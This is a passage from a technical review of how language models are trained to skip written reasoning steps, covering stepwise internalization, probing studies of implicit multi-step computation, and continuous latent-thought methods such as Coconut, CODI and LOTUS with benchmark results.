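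Training on answers alone is almost useless for this task because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 secret bits still guesses right only half the time, since the missing bit flips the answer as often as not. Earlier work had proved that no method relying on slightly imprecise gradients can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples that show only answers. If the examples also show the intermediate products, even a one-layer network can learn it.

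The intermediate products form a tree. Multiplying 16 secret bits in pairs gives a bottom row of 8 products, the next row has 4, then 2, then the answer, for a total of 15. Huang and colleagues remove a whole row at each training stage, first the 8 products, then the 4, then the 2, whereas the simplest form of Stepwise Internalization would remove one product at a time. Removing whole rows takes log₂ *k* stages for *k* secret bits (four for 16 bits), and in each stage one more layer learns to compute one row.

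They also don't shorten the text. A zero replaces each removed product, and this *padding token* keeps a position where the network can compute the product internally. The network can compute all the products in a row in parallel, each at its own position, and the next layer can use them. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) used placeholders in the same way for a translation task, replacing the intermediate texts from first to last between 10% and 60% of the way through training. The rows of dots that failed to help LaMDA look similar, but LaMDA hadn't been trained to use them.

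The theorem covers a network with log₂ *k* layers that takes one large gradient step per stage. Each layer has to learn which two values to multiply. The gradient towards the right pair is of order 1/*n*², and with slightly more than *n*² examples per stage, the noise falls below that. The training procedure then rounds the attention weights to whole numbers, which removes the remaining noise. Rounding also protects layers that have finished learning, because later gradients on them are so small that rounding removes their effect. The trained network gives the right answer in one pass, with an error that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

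The proof relies on a network designed around the answer. Only its attention weights are trained. A fixed function replaces the feed-forward step and turns the average of two bits into their product. Fixed gates set which row of the tree each layer computes, and a mask lets positions attend only to lower rows. The proof also requires *k* to be a power of two and to grow in proportion to *n*. When the researchers trained a four-layer network of this kind on 30 bits with 16 secret ones, the loss jumped each time they removed written steps and then fell back. The network ended with 100% accuracy, and its layers attended almost entirely to the correct pairs.

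So training can find an internal algorithm this way, at least when each layer already has a place for its part of the algorithm. But parity has a short parallel method, and the proof doesn't apply to problems that lack one. Huang and colleagues add that large language models would need a rule for dividing a chain into stages, since ordinary reasoning rarely forms a neat tree.

### Larger models since 2024

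Later work has improved on the GPT-2 and Mistral results for small models, mostly with other methods. *SIM-CoT* (2025), which uses latent thoughts, reports beating written steps on GPT-2 by 2.1%. Coconut, another latent-thought method, adopts the gradual removal of written steps.

Larger models have mostly used a switch between thinking at length and answering at once. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have both modes, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). In the second mode, the software inserts an empty thinking section, and the model has learned to reply straight after it. A good score in this mode is weak evidence that the model has internalized its reasoning, because the reply can still contain worked steps, as *HyperThink* (2026) points out.

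*Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test on such models. It trained Qwen and Mistral models on synthetic reasoning about long documents, with a control token that switches the learned reasoning on or off. With both the training and the token, the models scored 3.3 and 9.9 points higher than with neither. Models given the token but not the reasoning data fell far short of this improvement, and models trained on the data lost much of the gain when the token was off. The final versions no longer wrote out their reasoning, and a version that did used 12.4 times as many tokens. However, the answers still averaged well over a hundred tokens, so they could have included some visible reasoning. The training also didn't remove the written steps gradually, so the paper doesn't test Stepwise Internalization. In *Enhancing Non-Core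 Language Instruction-Following in Speech LLMs via Semi-Implicit Cross-Lingual CoT Reasoning* (2025), a speech model that internalized part of its chain of thought gave worse responses as more of the chain was internalized.

Two other studies moved reasoning into the prompt without changing the weights. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning switched off received a set of rules distilled from earlier attempts at the same kinds of task. On household tasks in a text game and on retail tasks, it did better than the same model with reasoning switched on, which used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many output tokens. The researchers think that much of the reasoning worked out the same policies in every episode, such as which check to run next or when not to give up. Putting those policies in the prompt amortizes that work.

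How well such rules replace reasoning varies by model. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that, with distilled prompts and thinking turned off, Qwen3 scored 16.8 points below its thinking mode, while Gemma-4 scored only 1.3 points below. The prompts also made the answers longer, apparently because the models had begun to reason briefly in them.

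## What models trained to skip steps compute inside

A model that has learned to skip its written steps may still carry them out in its layers, or it may reach the answer another way. Accuracy alone can't show which, so researchers have probed the hidden states, traced which tokens the attention heads attend to, and overwritten parts of the computation. Their results differ sharply from task to task.

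### Probing for the missing steps

Yijiong Yu made an early attempt in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, using short chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, where the values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. The model has to give A at once. Yu generated 2,000 problems with random values between 0 and 19 and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after each layer. For each layer and step, Yu trained a probe on 1,600 of the problems to predict the step's value from the hidden state, then tested it on the other 400.

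One of the two models was Qwen2.5-72B, an 80-layer general model prompted to answer directly. The other was the 32-layer Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained on GSM8K while gradually removing the written steps.

In Qwen, the probes detected the first value and the final answer in the later layers but hardly any of the values between them. In Mistral, the values appeared in order, with the signal for each starting to rise once the previous one had levelled off. They appeared in deeper layers when problems had more steps. For example, the signal for the second step's value rose sharply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model reached its last layer before it got to the fourth and fifth steps.

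But the model that computed its steps in order was much worse at the task. Yu also tried two changes that should not make a problem harder, listing the equations in reverse order and dividing every number by 10:

| Steps | Mistral, original | Mistral, reversed | Mistral, divided by 10 | Qwen, original | Qwen, reversed | Qwen, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
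| 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

With 20 possible values, a random guess is right 5% of the time, so Mistral did no better than chance on five-step problems. When Qwen2.5 models could write out their steps, even one with 1.5 billion parameters scored nearly 100% on every version.

Yu concluded that the trained model calculates step by step, while the prompted one probably relies on experience to guess well. The comparison is uneven, since Mistral has about a tenth of Qwen's parameters and had trained on word problems. The Qwen result also calls for caution, because the probes covered only the last token and would miss a value that the model worked out at the end of an earlier equation. The problems also don't require intermediate values, because the variable always comes first in its equation and adding the signed numbers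 in any order, such as 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, gives the answer. Still, reversed equations should not hurt a model that only added the signed numbers, and they hurt Qwen a lot at four and five steps.

### A multiplication model that stores pairs of digits

Bai and colleagues give the most detailed picture of an internalized computation. They trained a two-layer network on four-digit multiplication by gradually removing the written steps. One of their examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The model writes the product from the right, so it starts with 5, 6, 9. The 9 comes from three products of single digits, 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18, plus a carry of 1 from the previous column, which totaled 16. The model has already written the 6 of that 16, but the 6 doesn't determine the carry, because totals of 6 and 26 also end in 6. To get the carry, the model has to go back to the digits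 or to something it has stored about them.

The model stores pairs of digits. Once it starts reading the second number, each attention head in the first layer attends to two digits at each position, usually one from each number. At the token for the 0 in 5015, for example, one head collects the 3 and the 1 for the second product, and another collects the 1 and the 0 for the third. At the 5 on the right of 5015, the heads collect the digits of 3 × 5. The pairs that determine the carry are stored at the first digit of the answer. Before the model writes the 9, heads in the second layer attend to these few positions and retrieve all the information needed for that column. Bai and colleagues found a similar tree of attention for every digit of the answer.

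An attention head stores a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, not their product. This sum can identify the pair, so a later nonlinear step can multiply them. In the last hidden layer, the even digits lie at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of a parallel one, which suits arithmetic that wraps around at ten. The network trained on answers alone showed no such pattern.

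The researchers also changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits they depend on in the internalized model, but not in the directly trained model. A linear probe for the running total (the 19 in the example) had much smaller errors in the internalized model. Both networks received the same digits, so the input alone can't explain this difference. But the researchers did not overwrite a stored pair to see whether the answer changed to match, so the claim that the answer depends on the stored pairs is less secure than the rest of the account.

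The directly trained model never learned to connect the distant digits. The auxiliary loss fixed this by training two heads in the second layer to predict the running total. With this loss, the model learned the outer digits first and then the inner ones. It formed a similar attention tree but also had one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once, so the two kinds of training led to related but different procedures.

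Later work has confirmed the order of learning but disputed the diagnosis. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that Transformers learn to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit from both ends of the product inwards, even when the digits of the answer are put in various scrambled orders. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks directly on a million four-digit problems. In a single run without spaces between the digits, the network got 1% right, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. In three runs with spaces, the networks got 89%, 80% and 78% right. The researchers suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent one. So direct training can succeed when the format leaves room for the computation.

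They also tested whether the network's internal carry affects its answer. The network represents the carry as an angle on a ring in its hidden states, at the space before each digit. They copied this state from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10, choosing pairs whose column sums matched as closely as possible. For the fourth digit from the right, the answer changed to the one implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when they copied the state after the third of the six layers, and in 84% after the fifth. Because of the matching, the test can't distinguish whether the state holds the carry or the column's total. Either way, the network uses an intermediate result that it doesn't write out.

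Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distant connections come from writing the digits in a row and giving the network a fixed depth, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test. But it started with the products in the grid, learned from correct intermediate states, and could repeat its rule thousands of times. A fixed-depth model that answers directly has none of these advantages, so Bai and colleagues' explanation of its difficulty can still be right.

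### Chains that work in order and fail when shuffled

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch to predict only the answer to chains of one to five equations, such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every value is a single token. To stop the model from looking up intermediate results, they removed test problems whose earlier steps also appeared in the training set.

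When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never seen chains that long. To find out how, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations, once so that d stayed at 15 and once so that it became 9, and copied hidden states from each changed problem into the original. Copying the states after the second equation had little effect when d was still 15 but a strong effect when it was 9, so those states held the value of d, whatever numbers had produced it. Accuracy collapsed when the model could attend only to the last six tokens, the length of one equation, and recovered quickly once it could also attend to the end of the previous equation. By the definitions used here, this model runs a built-in algorithm.

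A model trained on shuffled equations solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and the order of the equations at test time made little difference. The errors depended on how often a variable was subtracted, as in b = 3 − a. With no such step, the model solved about 90% of five-step problems. With one, it solved between 9% and 20%, depending on the order of the equations, and with more than one, it was guessing. According to the researchers, the model adds up the signed numbers. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, this correctly gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 should change sign, and the model can only get this right by working out how the equations depend on each other.

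This shortcut is odd because it fails on the training data too. A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so adding up signed numbers solves only (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of five-step problems. The model scored only slightly higher. It seems to have learned the easy part of the task and then stopped improving.

Larger models and more data reduced the problem. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems in random order:

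| Model | No variable subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, twice the problem templates | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| The same, then ten times as many five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

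Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the basic flaw. But a model that solves 81% of problems with three subtracted variables can't just be adding up signed numbers. The model does worst on the problems in the last column, which make up only 0.4% of five-step training problems. Their rarity can't fully explain the failures, because the model trained on ordered equations saw just as few of them and its accuracy hardly varied with the number of subtractions.

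Large models not trained on the task showed the same weakness in 2024. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later steps subtracted a variable. It scored higher on nine-step problems without such subtractions, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty.

### Why the findings differ

In multiplication and in ordered chains of equations, the information the model needs is always in the same place. The third digit of a product depends on the same pairs of digit positions whatever the digits are, and in an ordered chain the previous result is always at the end of the previous equation. The layers can therefore learn one attention pattern and use it on every problem. In a shuffled chain, the model first has to find the equation that defines the variable it needs, and that equation's position changes from problem to problem.

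This would also explain why the Mistral model in Yu's study failed on reversed equations. On those problems, the probes still found the starting value but none of the later ones. The model had learned to carry out steps, but only for problems in a familiar layout.

Easier problems in the training data probably helped too, as they do in multiplication. Lin and colleagues' ordered model learned its procedure from answers alone, but its training data also included chains of one and two steps, whereas Bai and colleagues trained only on four-digit problems.

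Models can learn to chain lookups that vary from question to question, but they need a lot of data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions that combine two, three or four of them. With 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 questions were enough for two-fact problems. Three facts took ten times as many questions and four facts a hundred times as many, but with that much data the models answered new combinations almost perfectly. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four facts too, so the models needed more data mainly because there were more possible combinations. Training on easier questions first considerably reduced the amount needed.

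### What a probe can and cannot prove

Much of this evidence comes from probes, which can give both false positives and false negatives. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, first measured how often a probe misses a value that is present. Merin made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between the copies' hidden states must come from that digit. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that compared the copies read the digit from the hidden states at the end of the prompt with 85% accuracy, averaged across layers. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, scored between 13% and 27%. Even with 45,000 training questions, it reached only 52% at its best layer.

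A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, at least when the problems vary in wording. When only the numbers vary, ordinary probes read copied digits almost perfectly. Yu's problems are closer to this case, so the values that probes didn't find in Qwen probably weren't at the last token.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the value. Merin asked the same model for the capital of the country containing a given city, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. At the last token of the question, a simple readout identified the country correctly at least 92% of the time from layer 12 on. But when Merin replaced the entire hidden state at that token with one from a question about another country, the answer didn't change in any of the layers tested, up to layer 20. Replacing the state at the city's name produced the other country's capital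 in 82% to 84% of cases. The model computed and used an unwritten intermediate result, but not at the last token, where researchers usually probe.

The same model behaved differently on arithmetic. Merin gave it problems with two steps, b from two digits and then a from b and a third digit, and asked for a directly. A probe at the last token of the prompt could read b with up to 58% accuracy. To test whether the model carried b forward, Merin took the states at all five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer and replaced them, in every layer, with those from another problem. The answer changed to match the other problem's b in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the token of one of the original digits changed the answer in the corresponding way in 88% to 90% of cases. The model therefore seems to read the digits late and combine them near the end, perhaps from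 a memorised table. A related test changed the answer in 8% of cases, so the model may carry something forward weakly.

This supports Yu's finding that a model only prompted to skip steps doesn't work through the steps of such sums. Merin's method is stronger than Yu's, although the model is smaller and the chains are shorter. Merin did not run the test on a model trained by Stepwise Internalization.

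### How many steps fit into the layers

When a model does carry out steps internally, each step usually needs a result from an earlier layer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such studies, describes a staged process in which successive layers compute and transform intermediate results. Yao and colleagues found this in their four-fact model, where the intermediate people appeared one after another in deeper layers. The depth their models needed grew in proportion to the number of facts. They also proved a lower bound on depth for the hardest cases, but the proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the question, as *AgentVidBench* (2026) makes explicit in restating the theorem.

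The order of the layers can matter as well as their number. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes failures on unfamiliar two-fact questions to a layer-wise mismatch between representation and reasoning. For example, the model might find the first fact only after the layers that could have retrieved the second.

The number of layers needed per step varies between models. Mistral ran out of its 32 layers on five-step chains, while Lin and colleagues' 12-layer model, which had been trained on such chains, mostly solved seven-step ones. A network could use even fewer layers by merging neighbouring equations in parallel, as path doubling does with routes. Each equation in these chains either adds a number to the previous value or subtracts that value from a number, so two consecutive equations can be combined into one of the same kind, and seven steps would take three rounds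 of merging. The trained model seems to have taken the steps one at a time instead.

Training may also fail to find a procedure that the network has enough layers to carry out. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used graphs in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target, which forces it to trace the whole branch. Each model trained on a single branch length, with no easier problems. An eight-layer network with 1.6 million parameters learned to trace three steps but not four, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to trace five. When trained directly on six, seven or eight steps, the large models did no better than guessing, but models trained on shorter branches beat chance at up to eight. With written steps, the models learned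 to trace twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues also gradually removed the written steps from the small network's training. The network then traced six steps perfectly on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached when trained only on answers. The method did not fully work on more complex graphs, which they attribute to the network's limited capacity.

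## Replacing written steps with continuous vectors

A model that has dropped all its written steps runs no forward passes between the question and the answer. Latent thoughts add passes there without producing text.

When a model writes, the vector of the token it has just picked becomes the next input. A model with latent thoughts picks no token, and the top layer's last hidden state itself becomes the next input. Let U₀ be the vectors of the question's tokens, and let H(U) be the top layer's hidden state at the last position after the model has read U. Then, for *k* = 1, …, *K*,

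*z*ₖ = H(Uₖ₋₁), and Uₖ is Uₖ₋₁ with *z*ₖ added at the end.

After *K* steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer with U_K as input. Each thought carries the top layer's result into the next pass, as a written token does but LaMDA's dots did not. With six thoughts, a 12-layer GPT-2 runs seven passes, or 84 layers in sequence, before the first token of the answer.

### Coconut

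Training is difficult because nobody knows what the vectors should contain. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, borrowed the gradual removal of steps from Stepwise Internalization. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), starts with ordinary training on written solutions. At stage *k*, it replaces each of the first *k* written steps with *c* latent thoughts.

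One of the problems in their data concerns John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month and each cut costs $100, so how much does he pay in a year? With *c* = 2, the setting for math problems, the stages are:

| Stage | Latent thoughts | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
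| 1 | 2 | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 6 | (none) | 300 |

The last stage removes whatever text is left without adding thoughts, because only a minority of solutions have more than three steps.

A training example with *n* thoughts takes *n* + 1 forward passes. At stage 3, the first pass processes the question and a marker that opens the latent phase, and its last hidden state is the first thought. Five more passes produce the other thoughts. The seventh processes a closing marker and the remaining text. The loss measures only the model's predictions of that text, not how well the thoughts match the steps they replaced. At stage 1, for instance, the two thoughts lower the loss only if they help the model write 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 and what follows, so training favors thoughts that make the 2 from the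 deleted step available.

The gradient from the answer can reach the thoughts because every operation in between is continuous. Picking a word is a discrete choice that blocks the gradient, but passing a vector directly to the next step does not, so an error in the answer can adjust how the network computes its first thought. However, the passes must run one after another during training, whereas a model that trains on written steps can process the entire solution at once.

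At answer time, the researchers insert the opening marker after the question and run a fixed number of thoughts. Letting a small classifier decide when to stop worked about as well.

The experiments tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. ProntoQA asks whether a statement follows from a list of rules such as "each yumpus is a lorpus". ProsQA, built for these experiments, asks which of two categories someone belongs to, and its rules form a branching graph with many dead ends.

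| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Stepwise Internalization | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, no thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut's stages, a fixed "pause" token for each thought | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Latent thoughts, no stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

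The ProsQA result attracted the most attention because Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a kind of parallel search, in which one vector holds several possible next steps. But a model trained through the same stages without any latent thoughts reached 95.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from gradually removing the text. The researchers write that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks.

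On GSM8K the vectors did improve accuracy. Under the same schedule, it was 21.6% without thoughts, 24.1% with pause tokens and 34.1% with the vectors. Stepwise Internalization, the best method without thoughts, removes text in smaller portions and reached 30.0% with no extra passes, so the vectors' advantage over it is only about four points. Coconut took 0.09 seconds per problem, against 0.26 for written steps and 0.03 for a direct answer. Accuracy rose as *c* went from 0 to 1 to 2 but fell slightly at 3, where the loss spiked when a new stage began.

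### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that Coconut's training stages limited its performance. If the model learns a thought badly at one stage, every later stage builds on the mistake. Their method has no stages and trains a single network on two tasks throughout, with a third loss connecting them.

In the teacher task, the network learns to write the steps and then the answer. In the student task, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. The connection is at the colon of the phrase "The answer is:", just before the answer begins. At that point the teacher's hidden states depend on the written steps, and the student's depend on the thoughts. The total loss is

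L = α · L(teacher) + β · L(student) + γ · L(match),

where L(match) is the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, averaged over all layers. Its gradient changes only the student's side. Shen and colleagues chose this token because earlier research had found that its hidden state holds a lot of information about the answer. They also show, with a simplified formula for attention, that written steps shift this state by an added term, which the student can learn to reproduce.

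They delete the last written step from the teacher's text. In the grass problem that step is 100 × 3 = 300, which contains the answer. If it stayed in, the teacher could copy the 300, and its state at the colon would hold little information about the reasoning. GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K with the full method and 31.7% when the last step stayed in. Without the matching loss it scored 24.5%, although it still wrote good solutions when prompted to. A separate teacher, trained beforehand, gave 27.1%, which rose to 42.2% once the student was also trained to write steps. Training the student to write steps therefore seems to matter much more than having teacher and student in one network.

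| Model and training data | Written steps | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, solutions as equations | 44.1% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-2, solutions in sentences | 34.8% | 35.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, solutions as equations | 61.6% | 55.6% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, solutions in sentences | 54.1% | 49.7% | 30.9% |

CODI puts eight positions between question and answer: six thoughts and two markers. GPT-2 writes an average of 25 tokens when it reasons in equations and 62 when it reasons in sentences. CODI compresses the equations 3.1-fold and runs 2.7 times as fast; for sentences, the compression is 7.8-fold and the speedup is 5.9 times. Using more than six thoughts did not help. This may be because the first thought receives its training signal only through all the later ones, which Shen and colleagues raise as a limitation.

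Latent thoughts had matched written reasoning on grade-school math in GPT-2, but not in Llama, a more recent family of models from Meta.

### The gap on larger models

*SIM-CoT* compares the methods on four sizes of model. These are its GSM8K scores:

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% | 39.5% |
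| Coconut | 36.6% | 33.2% | – | – |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| CODI with step supervision | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% | 64.1% |

CODI trails written reasoning by 0.7 points on GPT-2 and by 10.7 on the 3B model. The gap doesn't grow from 3B to 8B, but written reasoning also hardly improves between those sizes. Compared with answering directly, CODI adds 22 to 24 points at every size, while written steps add 24 points on GPT-2 and 32 or 33 on the two largest models. The gap is wider on larger models because written steps help them more, while CODI's continuous thoughts help about as much as they do on GPT-2.

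The gap also depends on the problems. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems that the models had not trained on, CODI beat written steps by 2.3 points at 3B and by 5.0 at 8B. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the GSM8K problems, it did worse than written steps at both sizes.

Hao and colleagues got only small gains from Coconut on larger models, from 26.0% to 31.7% on a 3B model and from 42.2% to 43.6% on an 8B model. They suggest that these models have had so much training on language that switching to vectors is harder for them. But they also used one thought per step, instead of the two they used with GPT-2, and trained for fewer epochs, so the results are only roughly comparable with those for GPT-2.

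*SIM-CoT* reports that giving Coconut more thoughts generally improved accuracy up to four, but at five it collapsed to 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and their closest tokens were mostly numbers, with hardly any plus or minus signs. The paper attributes this to weak supervision, since Coconut's loss never specifies which vector should represent which step. The researchers therefore add a second language model during training, which receives only thought *k* and is trained to generate step *k*. They discard it afterwards, so it adds no computation at answer time.

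This raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8% and kept training stable with more thoughts. It added only 1.5 points to CODI on the 3B model, leaving CODI 9.2 points behind written steps. The collapse explains why researchers can't simply give a larger model more thoughts, but not why the same few thoughts recover less of the benefit of written steps as models grow.

### Many vectors in a few rounds

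Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, change both the number of vectors and what supervises them. Their method, LOTUS, places six blocks of 25 vectors between the question and the answer, one block for each step of a typical solution. All 150 positions go through the entire model together, and the results go through it again, as in a looped transformer whose repeated block is the whole network. If **E** is the set of learned starting vectors and **h**₍ₜ₎ the hidden states at the 150 positions after round *t*, then

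**h**₍ₜ₎ = the model's output for **E** + **h**₍ₜ₋₁₎, given the question.

After six rounds, the model's ordinary output layer has to predict the written solution from these states. Position *j* of block *i* must give the *j*-th token of step *i*, so in the grass problem the first block spells out 4 − 2 = 2, and the loss ignores unused positions. Training on written reasoning uses the same kind of target, but here the model predicts all the tokens at once. A second loss trains it to write the answer from the 150 vectors. At answer time, the model doesn't convert the vectors to text and writes only the answer, token by token.

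The step loss scores each position separately, so it would let one position follow 30 + 25 while its neighbour follows 25 + 30. Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss discourages such mismatches because it favours sets of vectors that jointly support the right answer. Their measurements are consistent with this, since the output layer's top choice matched the written solution's token 70.9% of the time with both losses but only about 9% with either loss alone.

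| | Written steps | LOTUS | CODI with step supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 44.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 1B | 58.4% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3B | 71.5% | 70.0% | 62.3% |

On the 3B model, LOTUS takes 133 milliseconds to produce its thoughts, 2.5 times as fast as written steps, which take 339. When the solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS was 6.9 times as fast as written steps and scored 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written steps and 55.9% for CODI.

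A difference of 1.5 points is within the noise, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and chance alone moves a score near 70% by about 2.5 points either way. Baselines also vary between groups: with written steps, a Llama 1B model scored 61.6% for Shen and colleagues and 58.4% in *SIM-CoT*. Chance and baseline differences can't easily explain the improvement over CODI, which is almost eight points even with step supervision. But the evidence comes from math word problems that nearly always take six steps or fewer. For longer solutions, LOTUS has to write out the remaining steps.

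Fan and colleagues also varied each part of the design on the 3B model. Accuracy was 49.7% with one vector per step, 67.5% with five and 70.0% with 25. The number of rounds mattered even more. Models trained with two, four and six rounds scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%, and the two-round model did far worse than one trained to answer directly. A six-round model trained with only the answer loss scored 63.3%, slightly above CODI with step supervision. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the extra positions and rounds, and the step targets add the last seven points.

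### Supervision, order and written solutions

Other methods also refine many vectors together. Fan and colleagues compare LOTUS with two of them, PCCoT and KaVa, which refine 24 vectors over three rounds and scored 54.7% and 65.7% respectively on the 3B model. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes another method, FLaRe, which uses two networks. The first compresses each written solution into a code of eight vectors, from which a decoder can restore the text. The second learns to turn random noise into such a code in 20 small steps, given the question, and then answers from the code. FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time.

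| Method | What supervises the hidden steps | Order of computation | Written solutions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The text that follows, in the end only the answer | One vector after another | Yes, removed in stages |
| CODI | The teacher's hidden states just before the answer | One after another | Yes |
| SIM-CoT | A second model that must write step *k* from thought *k* | One after another | Yes |
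| PCCoT | CODI's matching loss | 24 together, 3 rounds | Yes |
| KaVa | A compressed copy of what the teacher's attention layers store | 24 together, 3 rounds | Yes |
| LOTUS | The tokens of each written step | 150 together, 6 rounds | Yes |
| FLaRe | Codes compressed from written solutions | 8 together, 20 rounds | Yes, then also questions with answers only |

More detailed supervision has generally helped, but encoding solutions in more detail can lower accuracy. With 32 vectors instead of eight, FLaRe's decoder restored 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but answer accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4% in an early version of the method. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model has to produce all the vectors from the question alone, so every extra detail is one more thing it has to get right.

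Processing many vectors in parallel lets a model do more computation with little extra waiting time. When Fan and colleagues widened LOTUS from 6 to 300 positions at answer time, the thinking phase took only 30 milliseconds longer, because the number of rounds stayed at six. In Coconut and CODI, each additional vector requires another pass.

All seven methods train on written solutions. Hao and colleagues tried to do without them by training Coconut in its final form from the start, but it scored no better on GSM8K than a model trained on answers alone. LOTUS reached 63.3% with only the answer loss, while a model of the same size that answered directly scored 38.3%, which suggests that a better architecture reduces the need for guidance. FLaRe comes closest to learning from answers alone. In its second training stage, the model proposes several codes for each new question, the decoder writes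 them out as text, and the codes that lead to the correct answer become training targets. However, the decoder first had to learn from hundreds of thousands of written solutions.

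## Whether the continuous vectors carry the reasoning

When a model writes a reasoning step, it commits to one option. A continuous vector can mix several, and Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut uses this to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. If so, the model uses the vectors to carry out an algorithm on each new question. Two other explanations fit the same accuracy. The vectors may be *placeholders*, which give the network room to compute but whose content makes no difference, or training may have changed the weights so much that the model doesn't need the vectors.

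Researchers can tell these explanations apart by replacing or deleting the latent thoughts. If the vectors carry the reasoning, replacing them with thoughts from another question should lead to wrong answers. If they are placeholders, replacing them with copied thoughts or random numbers should do little harm, but deleting their positions should reduce accuracy. If the trained weights produce the answer without the extra positions, deleting them should do little harm too.

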